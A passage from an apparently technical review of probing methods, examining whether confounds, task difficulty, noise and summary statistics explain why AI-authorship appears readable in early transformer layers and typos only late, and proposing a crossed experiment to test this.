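When Laubrock shuffled the authorship labels within each group of related texts, the mean AUC fell to 0.50. This makes it very unlikely that the original scores came from a leak between training and test texts or from a scoring error. The test doesn't measure how well the probe can learn a word list, because shuffling also destroys the connection between the words and the labels, so a classifier that used only word counts would fall to chance too.

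Laubrock also checked whether choosing the penalty strength had inflated the scores. In a stricter version of the cross-validation, d′ on the chat messages fell by only 0.03 on average, though by as much as 0.20 in one case.

Quaremba and colleagues reduced each activation to 100 numbers, so their probes had far fewer weights than the 1,500 training texts. A linear rule with 100 inputs can almost never fit random labels for that many texts. Across twelve sets of texts, probes on the reduced and full activations differed in AUC by at most 0.006. On the harder Wikipedia tasks, the full activations did better by 0.007 to 0.016. Changing the strength of the penalty a thousandfold changed AUC by at most 0.002. But these scores are averaged over all layers, so they don't show that the onset is equally insensitive to the penalty.

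More complex probes did worse than the linear one at a middle layer. This suggests that the linear probe isn't missing much that a neural network could learn from the same number of texts. It is weaker evidence that the true boundary is flat, because a neural network can also represent a flat boundary and may have overfitted. The test doesn't show what would happen in the first layer, where the linear probe is close to chance on the Wikipedia tasks. A nonlinear probe might do better there, which would move the onset earlier.

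None of these checks shows whether the early layers compute anything about authorship or only pass on the words from which the probe learns the difference. The checks also don't carry over to typos. Authorship is visible in the 100 directions that Quaremba and colleagues kept, but a few typos change the last activation only slightly, so the same reduction could remove most of their signal in the early layers. A researcher who used it for both features might find authorship early and typos late only because the reduction preserves authorship better.

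## Could the curve reflect quirks of the training texts?

Quirks of the training texts can shape a probe's curve, and they are more likely to explain an early rise for authorship than a late rise for typos. Most of these quirks are visible in the tokens, so a probe can use them before the network has done much processing. In the clearest known case, the last character of a text often indicated who wrote it.

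### Full stops and spaces

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained last-token probes on 113 classification tasks, including telling human text from ChatGPT-3.5 text. They used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where their probes worked best overall. They also used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into more specific features, and tested how well single features could do each task. For authorship, one feature had an AUC of 0.82. This feature responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation, although an automatic labelling tool described it as responding to statistical or numerical data.

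The researchers therefore looked at the last token of each text and found that AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human texts in a space. The ordinary probe seems to have learned this difference. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran it on about 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, punctuation was among the tokens it responded to most strongly.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how different the endings must have been. If p is the share of AI texts that end in a full stop and q is the share of human texts that do, a classifier that looks only at the ending has

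AUC = 1/2 + (p − q)/2

If the feature were a yes-or-no signal, an AUC of 0.82 would require a difference of 64 percentage points. The real feature isn't that simple, so this is only a rough guide. The ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.975, so it must have used more than this one feature, but the rest could include finer differences between endings as well as authorship.

The published result is for layer 20 only, but the same cue should work before the first layer. There, the vector at the last position is just the embedding of the last token, and a full stop and a space have different embeddings. A last-token probe would therefore start well above chance, and the curve would make it look as if the model registers AI authorship immediately. A probe on the average over 400 tokens would gain little from this cue, because the last token is only one of the 400.

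If the endings reveal nothing, a last-token probe should score at chance on the embeddings, which is quick to check. In the Wikipedia tasks of Quaremba and colleagues, the probe was close to chance even after the first layer, so endings can't have helped it much there. Adding the same final token to every text would lower the embedding score to chance without solving the problem, because attention in the first layer could copy the old ending to the new position. Cutting every text at the same kind of place, such as the end of a sentence, is safer.

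### Marks left by the collection process

Formatting can indicate AI authorship almost as well as the ending can. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) fits a logistic regression to 27 features that don't measure a text's meaning, such as length and the rates of punctuation, digits and capital letters. On three sets of scientific texts, the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and em dashes were enough on their own for an AUC between 0.943 and 0.997.

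The paper distinguishes real differences in style from artifacts of how the documents were collected. For example, if extracting human papers from PDFs left odd line breaks, a probe that uses those breaks has learned nothing about authorship. A probe that uses word length has learned something about authorship if AI models use longer words than scientists do, though that difference may not hold elsewhere.

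Kuznetsov and colleagues found similar problems in COLING, the collection of texts they used to study features of AI writing. Its human texts often have spaces before commas, probably because of how they were processed, and one GPT-4 model put double line breaks in almost every text. The researchers suspect these inconsistencies arose because COLING combines datasets by different authors. Because of the inconsistencies, they checked which of their features were most sensitive to text length and odd punctuation.

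Cleaning the texts can introduce new quirks. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of social media posts about disasters, removed user mentions that occurred only in the AI posts. This left a retweet marker with no name after it in 10.8% of the AI posts and none of the human ones. The prompt can also introduce quirks. Em dashes appeared in 21.3% of the AI posts written with an emotional framing and 0.3% of the other AI posts, so a probe trained on the emotional posts could learn a cue that is nearly absent from the rest.

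### At what depth would each quirk help?

The table lists the depth at which each confound should first help a probe. These depths are predictions based on how the models work and on the results on read position. Nobody has measured them side by side.

| Confound | Probe on the average over the text | Probe on the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation | hardly at all | before the first layer |
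| Formatting | before the first layer | first few layers, or earlier if it affects the ending |
| Topic and genre | before the first layer, through vocabulary | first few layers |
| Length | weakly before the first layer | before the first layer in models such as GPT-2, otherwise the first few layers |
| Generator (which AI model wrote the text) | before the first layer, through favourite words | first few layers |
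| Fluency | partly before the first layer, through rare words | increasingly in the middle and late layers |

How early a probe can read a text's length depends on how the model tracks word order. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so the last token's vector reveals the length before any processing. Llama models bring in position only through attention, so length becomes readable slightly later. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that separated news articles by topic with an AUC of about 0.99, apparently because the texts in the two classes differed in length. But *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* found that length was a confound in only two of the collections.

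If one model wrote all the AI texts, the probe can learn features of that model's writing instead of features common to AI writing. For instance, the classifier that Ardoin and colleagues trained on Ministral's summaries was much less accurate on summaries by Llama models.

Most of these confounds would make authorship readable in early layers, because they depend on which tokens a text contains. They could also make typos readable in early layers if the texts with typos came from a different source than the clean ones. Fluency is the main exception, because a word's predictability depends on the words before it, and the model computes this through successive layers.

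### Detectors that follow how typical a text is

In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) argues that many detectors mainly measure how typical a text is of the writing a language model saw in training. Both AI text and polished human prose tend to be typical in this sense.

The main test uses three BERT-like models that were not trained to detect AI text. In each model, Smirnov computed the direction from the average activation for informal human texts to the average for AI texts. The informal texts came from HC3, an early collection of human and ChatGPT answers. Smirnov then measured how well this direction separated other human texts from the informal ones. Since humans wrote both groups, a direction that tracked only authorship would do no better than chance, an AUC of about 0.5.

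| Human texts compared with the informal ones | ELECTRA | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 0.806 | 0.944 | 0.834 |
| Formal essays by native speakers | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| Exam essays by non-native speakers | 0.090 | 0.204 | 0.064 |

Newspaper articles and formal essays score as much more AI-like on the direction than informal answers do. The non-native essays, which are less predictable to a language model, score as less AI-like. Removing the effect of text length lowered the newspaper figures by at most 0.022.

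The high values are partly due to the method, because the informal texts define the human end of the direction and almost any other collection would probably fall closer to the AI end. This can't explain why the non-native essays lie beyond the human end, but the typicality account does predict that result.

Fine-tuning didn't remove the problem, since an ELECTRA detector trained in the usual way classified 33.5% of the newspaper articles as AI-written. Fine-tuning hardly changed the activation Smirnov measured after ELECTRA's first layer but greatly changed the one after the twelfth. If Pangram behaves similarly, the early part of its authorship curve may come mostly from its base model and may partly reflect how formal the texts are.

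Typicality is only part of the explanation. After Smirnov removed the part of the detectors' scores that the original activations could predict, the remainder still separated AI from human text with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.86, though it did not carry over to new AI models. The typicality direction also fails on newer text. Its AUC for distinguishing text by commercial AI models of 2025 from newspaper articles was between 0.25 and 0.50, so it often rated the articles as more AI-like than the AI text. A simple classifier based on short character sequences had an AUC of 0.981 on held-out texts. It also wrongly flagged most of the newspaper articles, but it did not show the reversal for non-native writing.

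The reversal seems to contradict a well-known earlier finding. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors. They wrongly labeled more than half of a set of exam essays by non-native writers as AI-written, but few essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the false-positive rate rose from 5.19% to 56.65%, and the essays became more predictable.

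Both results could be right, because non-native writing is predictable when the writer uses a few common words correctly and unpredictable when the writer makes many errors. The two studies used different exams and compared the essays with different native writing. This explanation needs testing, but if it is right, "non-native" is too broad a category to have a fixed place on a scale from human to AI.

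In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers, each in its original form and after professional editing. The editors corrected grammar and punctuation and improved the wording, but the author and content stayed the same, so the study did not have to compare different groups of writers. Among documents from before ChatGPT, the detector MAGE flagged 16.7% of the originals and 7.6% of the edited versions. LastDE+, which relies on a language model's probabilities, flagged more of the edited versions (27.3%) than of the originals (19.9%).

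The score changes were large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the detectors. Still, the same edits can make a text look more human to one detector and more like AI to another. A probe might therefore associate errors with human writing or with AI writing, depending on which detector it was trained on.

### Predictability in the late layers

A fluency confound can grow towards the output because the last layers prepare the model's prediction of the next token. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, shows how much of a probe's success can come from this prediction. The probes estimated the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Carmichael asked whether the activations contain information about such errors beyond what the model's confidence provides, measuring confidence as the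 highest probability the model gives to any token.

In GPT-2, the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. Controlling for confidence and the size of the activation lowered the correlation to 0.289, and confidence accounted for nearly all of the drop. The correlation fell to 0.211 after also controlling for the spread of the predicted probabilities. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and activation size removed 60.3% of the correlation on average. The reduction was smallest in GPT-2, at 44%.

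For a single control z, the correlation that remains between x and y is

r(xy | z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √( (1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²) )

Suppose a typo probe's score correlates at 0.5 with the presence of typos and at −0.7 with the model's confidence, and typos correlate at −0.5 with confidence. After controlling for confidence, the correlation between the score and typos is (0.5 − 0.35) / √(0.51 × 0.75), or about 0.24. Roughly half of the original correlation could then come from the model's lower confidence about what comes next.

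The model's uncertainty about the next token could make the typo curve rise in the later layers. A misspelled word often makes the next token harder to predict, and this uncertainty should become easier to read from activations closer to the output. A probe could score well by detecting it, but would confuse typos with rare names, sudden changes of topic and anything else that raises the model's uncertainty. In GPT-2, the correlation that remained after controlling for confidence was highest at layer 8 of 12, so a curve that doesn't control for confidence may peak at a different depth.

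The effect is probably smaller for typos and authorship than for loss, which is by definition closely related to confidence. For authorship, Ardoin and colleagues found that predictability alone separated their summaries no better than chance, while the probes separated them almost perfectly. Nobody seems to have run the same check for typos.

Controlling for confidence can also remove too much. If a typo makes the model unsure, subtracting that uncertainty removes part of the model's response to the typo. A typo curve that disappears after this control would show only that the probe detected nothing beyond the uncertainty. To find out whether the typos caused the uncertainty, we would have to compare the same texts with and without them.

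### When typos and authorship go together

People make more typos than AI models do, so typos and authorship are confounded. A probe trained to detect one can learn to detect the other instead.

Suppose half the texts are human, and typos occur in 70% of the human texts and 30% of the AI texts. A probe that knows only who wrote each text can label every human text as having typos and every AI text as clean, which is right 70% of the time. With Pangram's accuracy of 0.83 after layer 2, the same strategy would be right in

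0.83 × 0.7 + 0.17 × 0.3 ≈ 0.63

of cases, assuming that the authorship errors are unrelated to the typos. A typo probe could therefore rise above chance at layer 2 without detecting a single misspelling.

The resulting typo curve would be a flatter copy of the authorship curve, starting at 63% and levelling off at 70%. The supposed typo curve instead stays at chance in layers where authorship is already readable. This suggests that typos were about equally common in the AI and human texts used for it, or that the typo probe was too weak to detect even the authorship signal. Authorship is therefore a poor explanation for a late jump, unless typos correlate with some property that the network separates only near the output.

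Some collections weaken or reverse the usual link between AI authorship and clean spelling. The RAID benchmark includes AI texts with misspellings added to fool detectors. Smirnov's detector, built from probes on several frozen models, kept an AUC of at least 0.997 on RAID's misspellings and five other kinds of attack. These probes could evidently recognise AI text without clean spelling.

Errors may still affect a text's AI score. Smirnov reports that editing a human text to make it more typical raises its score, and correcting typos probably makes a text more typical. Making typos equally common in human and AI texts stops a probe for one label from using the other as a shortcut.

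### Controlling the texts

Researchers can remove many differences in topic by using matched pairs, in which an AI writes a text on the same subject as a human text, for the same purpose and at about the same length. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) includes a target length in its prompts, which helps match the lengths. Researchers can also match lengths after the texts are written. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), which probes whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use, selects texts so that both classes have the same distribution of lengths.

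Matching pairs of texts controls only for the features the researcher chose to match. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) trains a toxicity probe on pairs of toxic sentences and polite rewrites, and concludes that the probe must detect the intent to harm because both versions have the same topic. But the polite version presumably lacks the insults, so a list of rude words might distinguish the two just as well. AI and human texts on the same topic can also differ in formality, formatting and how they end.

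Pairs also create a problem if the two versions of a text are split between the training and test sets. A probe that has memorised the clean version in training will tend to label the version with typos clean too. This is a real risk for typos, because even a typo ten tokens before the end hardly changes the activation at the last token. The misspelled test text would therefore lie very close to a training text with the opposite label, which could push the probe's accuracy to chance or below in layers where typos are readable.

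The bias can also go the other way. If one human article has several AI versions, a probe that detects the topic can predict "AI" and usually be right. Keeping all versions of a source in the same split, as Laubrock did, prevents both errors. It doesn't help with quirks that every text in a class shares, such as the full stops in the ChatGPT texts, because those appear in both the training and test sets.

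To check for shared quirks in the training texts, a researcher can train one baseline classifier on length and formatting and another on short sequences of words or characters, then compare both with the probe at each layer. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for benchmark questions in a model's training data, calls for the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts, as well as a control with random labels. If the surface classifier matches the probe at layer 2, the probe's score is no evidence that the first two layers did more than pass on the words.

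But the probe may use different cues from the baseline even when their scores are equal. If the probe scores higher, it may be using a surface difference that the baseline missed rather than a deeper cue. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) goes further by predicting the activations from format features, such as the source of each question and the number of answer options, subtracting that prediction, and probing what remains. This can remove too much. If all the human texts come from one website and all the AI texts from one model, subtracting the effect of the source also removes the average difference between human and AI writing. No calculation can then separate the two, so the researcher needs other texts.

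The natural next step is to test the probe on a new collection, because a probe that relied on stray spaces in one collection should do badly on another that lacks them. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* does this because its probes could reach nearly 100% accuracy on their original data from format alone. It also trains probes on every combination of format and label, so that format no longer predicts the label.

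Poor transfer is harder to interpret. Laubrock's news probe, which put the chat messages in the wrong order, could have learned either a quirk of the news articles or a real difference that doesn't apply to students. Good transfer can also mislead if both collections share an artefact. A useful depth profile would therefore show the transfer score beside the ordinary score at every layer. If the early layers do well only on the original collection, the early onset probably reflects something specific to that collection.

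We can test a suspected cue directly by changing only that cue in a text. To test for the effect Kantamneni and colleagues found, we could remove the final full stop from an AI text, or add one to a human text, and measure how much the probe's score changes at each layer. For typos, we could misspell a single word, which keeps the topic, author and genre the same.

Adding a misspelling still usually increases the number of tokens and introduces word fragments, so the comparison should include correctly spelled words split into the same number of tokens, as in the experiment by Tsuji and colleagues. Random letter swaps may also differ from the mistakes people make. A probe trained on them might detect impossible letter sequences early in the network but miss "form" written for "from". Natural edits, such as the professional corrections that Park and colleagues studied, are realistic but change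 grammar, punctuation and vocabulary together, so we can't tell which change moved the score.

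## How can the depths of two different features be compared?

We can compare the depths of two features only if their probes are trained on about equally hard tasks and use the same activations from the same texts. A statement such as "the detector registers authorship at layer 2 and typos at layer 38" doesn't meet that standard. AI vocabulary appears throughout a text, while a typo affects only a few tokens. One set of labels may contain more mistakes than the other, the two probes may have different maximum scores, and a good position for reading one feature may be a poor one for the other. Any of these differences can make the two onset layers differ even if the network processes both features at the same depth.

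### Why an easier task seems to come first

Suppose two signals start at the same point and grow steadily, but the authorship signal grows four times as fast. After layer l, d′ is 0.4 × l for authorship and 0.1 × l for typos. Accuracy is Φ(d′/2), as given earlier, so an accuracy of 0.6 requires a d′ of about 0.51, which authorship reaches at layer 2 and typos at layer 6. An accuracy of 0.9 requires a d′ of about 2.56, which authorship reaches at layer 7 and typos at layer 26. The difference in signal strength causes the whole gap, which widens from 4 layers to 19 under the stricter threshold.

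In this model, the onset layers differ by roughly the same factor as the signal strengths, so a typo signal would have to be about 19 times weaker than the authorship signal to cross the threshold at layer 38 instead of layer 2. In the earlier examples with 400 tokens, it was only about three times weaker (a d′ of 0.6 compared with 2). A weak signal that grows steadily would also produce a slow rise, but the supposed typo curve stays flat and then jumps. Difficulty alone is therefore unlikely to explain so large a gap, though real signals may not grow steadily.

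Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, their study of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. Their probes detected which parts of a protein line a pocket where other molecules bind. Before probing the model, they made pairs of artificial data sets with the same noise and true onset but different signal strengths, so any difference in measured onset was a delay caused by strength. They would attribute a difference in the real data to timing only if it exceeded this delay.

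Wrong labels also delay an onset. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, a probe with a true accuracy of a appears to have an accuracy of

a′ = (1 − 2ε)a + ε

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a probe score of 0.83 drops to 0.76. Typo labels are more likely to be wrong than authorship labels, because a human text labelled "clean" may contain unnoticed mistakes.

Some tasks also have a low ceiling. Garg suggests placing each score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the full input:

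U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. The probes had an R² (the share of variation they explained) of 0.81 on one data set and 0.57 on another. But the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probes recovered similar shares of the available range, 57% and 52%.

In the earlier example, the accuracy ceiling for detecting careless typing in 25-word messages was 0.71. Measured from chance (0.5), a probe with an accuracy of 0.68 covers 0.18/0.21, or 86%, of the possible range. An authorship probe with an accuracy of 0.83 and a ceiling of 1 covers only 66%. Yet with an onset threshold of 0.75, authorship would have an onset and careless typing would not, because its ceiling is below the threshold.

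A task can also be too easy to show any differences between layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained probes on Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, to tell navigation questions from logic questions. The probes performed at their maximum at every layer because words such as "True" and "and" were enough to distinguish the two kinds of question.

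When two probes use different examples, the comparison varies the examples as well as the feature. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) warns about this when it compares the pitch of speech with voicing (whether the vocal cords are vibrating). Its pitch probe received only voiced moments, so the two curves describe different sets of sounds.

### Three ways to summarise a curve

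Besides the onset layer, researchers often summarise a depth profile by its peak layer, where the score is highest, or by its centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by each layer's score.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, calculate the centre of mass as

Centre of mass = Σ l · a_l / Σ a_l

where a_l is the probe's accuracy at layer l.

In a hypothetical network with ten layers, numbered 0 to 9, a probe for feature A scores 0.83, 0.90 and 0.95 at the first three layers and 1.0 at the rest. A probe for feature B scores at chance (0.5) through layer 7 and 0.9 at layers 8 and 9.

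| Statistic | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Onset, threshold 0.75 | 0 | 8 |
| Onset, threshold 0.95 | 2 | none |
| Peak layer (the first, if tied) | 3 | 8 |
| Centre of mass, raw accuracy | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Centre of mass, chance subtracted | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| Centre of mass, lowest layer subtracted | 5.4 | 8.5 |

The two onsets are eight layers apart with a threshold of 0.75, while the raw centres of mass are less than half a layer apart. Raw accuracy hides the difference because a probe at chance still adds 0.5 at every layer. For feature B, chance accounts for 5.0 of the total of 5.8, and its average position is layer 4.5, the middle of the network. The real signal accounts for the other 0.8, at an average position of 8.5. The weighted average of the two positions is

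(5.0 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 8.5) / 5.8 ≈ 5.1

The same thing would happen in a larger network. If we probed every even layer from 2 to 40 and typos were readable only at layers 38 and 40, with an accuracy of 0.9, the raw centre of mass would be 22.3. A flat curve would have a centre of 21.

Subtracting chance solves this problem but makes the result sensitive to noise. If feature B's probe happened to score 0.48 instead of 0.50 at the first eight layers, those layers would have negative weights and the centre of mass would be 9.75, beyond the last layer. With a score of 0.52, the centre would be 7.7. Tikhomirova and Wulff avoid negative weights by subtracting the score of the lowest layer. In the example, this also removes most of feature A's early signal and moves its centre from 4.8 to 5.4.

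Even without noise, the centre of mass doesn't show at which layer a feature first becomes readable. Feature A is readable from layer 0, but its centre is near the middle because it stays readable to the end. A feature readable only at layers 4 and 5 would have almost the same centre.

Diera and Scherp trained probes on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B to recognise how two words are related, for example as synonyms or antonyms. The centre of mass of probe accuracy was near the middle of the network for every relation in every model, while the peak layers varied without a consistent order. They conclude that most of the signal is in the middle layers. But the best layer was only 0.02 to 0.09 more accurate than the average layer, and they did not subtract chance accuracy. These results are hard to interpret because nearly flat curves would have given the same centres.

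The peak layer has the opposite weakness, because tiny differences can move it a long way. Feature A scores 1.0 at seven layers, so a single misclassified text could move its peak from layer 3 to layer 4 or beyond. The peak also depends on which score is used. In the BERT-like models that Tikhomirova and Wulff tested, the last fifth of the network contained 30% of the best layers when they used raw scores, but only 7% after they subtracted the scores for shuffled values.

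### How noise creates a false onset

Researchers often require several layers in a row to pass the threshold so that noise is less likely to produce a false onset. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues show that three layers may not be enough. They simulated a network with 65 stages in which a weak signal began at stage 20. They gave neighbouring stages strongly correlated noise because each layer of a transformer only adds to the residual stream. The three-layer rule put the onset at stage 1, while requiring five layers in a row correctly put it at stage 20.

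The researchers then measured how often each rule produces a false onset in real activations. They shuffled the labels 100 times and used each shuffle at all 48 layers, which gave 100 complete chance curves with realistic correlations between layers. The threshold at each layer was the 96th lowest of the 100 chance scores. A rule that required only one layer above the threshold produced a false onset in about 70% of the chance curves. The three-layer rule did so in 12 to 17%, and the five-layer rule in 4 to 7%, close to the intended 5%.

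The five-layer rule has a serious drawback for typos, because it can't detect a feature that becomes readable only in the last four layers. In a network with 40 layers, the latest onset it can report is layer 36. It would work better to record each chance curve's highest score at any layer and set the threshold so that only 5% of these scores exceed it. A single layer above the threshold is then enough to count as an onset, but a weak signal is easier to miss.

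Authorship may have the opposite problem. In Boltz-1, the pocket information was already above the threshold after the first layer for all four groups of proteins, so the onsets could not differ. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had planned a second measure for this case, the first layer that reaches 90% of the total gain over the starting score:

score(l) ≥ score(0) + 0.9 × (highest score − score(0))

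This gave layers 14, 15, 17 and 22 for the four groups. In the ten-layer example, it gives layer 3 for feature A and layer 8 for feature B. It measures when most of the improvement is complete, not when a feature first becomes readable.

*Decoding Probing* (2024), a study of grammar in GPT-2 XL, also measures depth relative to each task's own peak. It first excluded 26 of its 67 tasks because a classifier using averaged word vectors already did well on them. A similar rule might exclude AI authorship in Laubrock's news and textbook collections, where word counts alone separated the classes almost perfectly.

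### Sixteen categories in three bins

Exact layer rankings need more data than many studies have. In the ICML 2026 workshop study *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained 128 probes across the layers of four instruction-tuned models. Some categories of task, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable earlier than others, but the 215 prompts covered 16 categories, so each had only about 13.

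Bouwens groups the layers into early, middle and late bins instead of ranking the categories by exact layer. To compare the order of the categories in two models, one calculates a rank correlation, and with 16 categories the study had an 80% chance of detecting such a correlation only if it was about 0.65 or higher. The usual approximation gives the same figure:

ρ = tanh( (1.96 + 0.84) / √(16 − 3) ) ≈ 0.65

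By this formula, detecting a correlation of 0.3 with the same reliability would take about 85 categories. Adding prompts would make each category's position more precise but would not add categories to the correlation.

The order also depended on how Bouwens scaled the activations. The standard method subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. The resulting order correlated at only 0.287 with the order from unscaled activations, and at 0.101 with the order after scaling each prompt's activation to the same length. With 16 categories, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, so there is little evidence that the detailed order holds when the scaling changes.

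Broad bins of layers would be enough for our question, since layers 2 and 38 of a 40-layer network are clearly in different bins. Broad bins protect against small errors in position, but they don't correct for differences in difficulty between the features, which can move a feature from one bin to another.

### Matching the difficulty

Changing only the mix of examples can reverse the order of two features. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) showed this in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, using seven tasks and the expected-layer measure of Tenney and colleagues. They grouped the examples by context length, the number of tokens the model must process to make the prediction. At every range of lengths, grammatical relations had a lower expected layer than named entities. But the order reversed if the grammatical examples all spanned at least nine tokens and the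 named-entity examples spanned only three to five. Varying the mix of lengths could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

Their solution is to compare the tasks at each length and average the differences with the same weights for both:

Difference = Σ P(c) · [E₂(c) − E₁(c)]

Here E₁(c) and E₂(c) are the expected layers of the two tasks at context length c, and P(c) is the share of examples with that length. This calculation made the gap more than 50 times as large for one pair of tasks and reduced it by 86% for another.

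We can do the same for authorship and typos by using difficulty in place of context length. The typo rate is easy to adjust. In the earlier example of averaging over 400 tokens, increasing the typo tokens from three to ten would raise d′ from 0.6 to 10 × 4/20 = 2, the same as for authorship. We can also make authorship harder to detect by using shorter texts, but then both probes should use those texts.

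The meaning of "equally hard" is less obvious. One option is to choose a typo rate at which both probes have the same peak score. The curves then have equal heights, so their shapes can be compared, but the peak itself depends on what the network does. Another option is to choose a typo rate at which a classifier that uses only short sequences of characters scores the same on both tasks. This measures difficulty outside the network, but the classifier may use different cues from the probe. If the typo onset stays late under both definitions, unequal difficulty is a much less likely explanation for the delay.

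### A crossed experiment

A crossed design would allow a fair test, because it makes typos equally common in human and AI texts. It could work as follows:

1. Collect human texts and have several AI models write on the same topics at the same lengths. Correct any existing spelling mistakes.
2. Copy every text and add typos to the copy. This gives four equal groups: human clean, human with typos, AI clean and AI with typos.
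3. Run all the texts through an open base model and a detector fine-tuned from it. Save the embeddings and the activations at every layer.
4. At each layer, train one probe for authorship and one for typos on exactly the same activations. Do this at the last token, for the average over the text, and at the last piece of a misspelled word, using the same word in the clean copy.
5. Repeat the experiment at several typo rates, and with and without rescaling the activations.

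The usual data controls would still be necessary, including correctly spelled words split into extra tokens. Adjusting the typo rate can match difficulty when probing the average or the last token, but difficulty at the misspelled word itself depends more on the kind of typo. For example, "Youneg" is probably easier to detect there than "form" written for "from".

The main result would be the gap between the two onsets:

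Gap = typo onset − authorship onset

To estimate the uncertainty in the gap between the two features' depths, we would repeatedly draw source topics at random with replacement, retrain both probes and recalculate the gap. The middle 95% of the gaps is a bootstrap interval. All versions of a topic, including repeated draws, have to stay in the same split. Diera and Scherp resampled only their test texts, which leaves out the uncertainty from training the probes. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues resampled whole families of related proteins, which made their intervals about twice as wide as resampling single proteins did.

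In some draws, the typo probe may never pass the threshold. We should count the onset in those draws as later than the last layer, because leaving them out would make typos appear to become readable earlier than they do. The interval may also be wide. In the simulation by Rahimimovassagh and colleagues, the interval for the weak signal covered 22 of the 65 stages even when the estimated onset was exactly right.

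The explanations for a late typo signal predict different results:

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Typos are the harder task | The gap shrinks as the typo rate rises and disappears at equal difficulty |
| The trace reaches the last token late | The onset is late at the last token but early at the misspelled word |
| Averaging dilutes the typos | The onset is late for the average, moves earlier with more typos, and is early at the misspelled word |
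| The last layers prepare exact tokens | The base model shows a late rise, and the detector probably a weaker one |
| Fine-tuning makes typos useful | The detector shows a late rise that the base model lacks |
| The penalty hides typos in early layers | Rescaling moves the onset earlier |

The onset at the misspelled word is probably early, because David and colleagues measured a strong effect there. That result would support both late arrival and dilution, so we would need the results from the other two read positions to distinguish them. More typos should also make the task easier at the last token, so a response to the typo rate alone wouldn't be enough to show that dilution is the cause.

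We would need to report both onsets as well as the gap when comparing the base model with the detector, because fine-tuning could widen the gap by making authorship readable earlier without affecting typos. Fine-tuning may also change very little. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) trained probes on speech recognition models to predict how difficult a recording was to recognise. The probe score rose steadily to 0.646 at the last layer of the original model, and a fine-tuned model had a nearly identical curve, ending at 0.642. If the base model and the detector had equally similar typo curves, fine-tuning could not have caused the late rise.

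## Does the network use the feature at the depth where the probe finds it?

A network doesn't necessarily use a feature at the depth where a probe finds it. It can carry the feature through all its layers without using it, and when it does use it, the layers that matter may come well before or after the ones where the probe scores best. A probe score can't show whether the network uses the feature, because the network never receives the probe's output. Testing that requires intervening on the activations. A feature is always used for a particular output, such as the next token in an ordinary language model or the verdict of an AI-text detector.

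### Readable features that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode features that can't help with their task. They trained several older kinds of sentence-processing network to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set, the main verbs of both sentences were always in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. A comparison set of the same size mixed the tenses.

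The researchers then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences. Probes were 82.8% accurate on a typical network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% accurate on one trained on mixed tenses, where guessing would score 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects were similar (78.8% and 79.5%). The probes couldn't have memorised the test verbs, because those verbs did not occur in the probes' training sentences.

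Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. With random initial embeddings, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for networks trained on the full data. But the probe still detected tense about equally well whether or not tense was useful for the task. In an artificial task, a network only had to compare the first letters of two strings, yet a probe could detect whether a string contained a "c" that the researchers had inserted at random.

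The early authorship signal could be incidental in the same way. Information about a text's words is useful to a language model in many ways, even if none of its predictions depend on who wrote the text.

### Removing a feature from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed features from BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier for a feature and deleted the direction it used. For a direction w of length 1, the new activation is

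h′ = h − (w · h) w

They trained another classifier on what remained, deleted its direction as well, and repeated this until no linear classifier did better than always choosing the most common label. Since deleting any direction can do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

The table shows the results in percent for removal at the last layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, which is high because its input included the word it had to predict.

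| Feature | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
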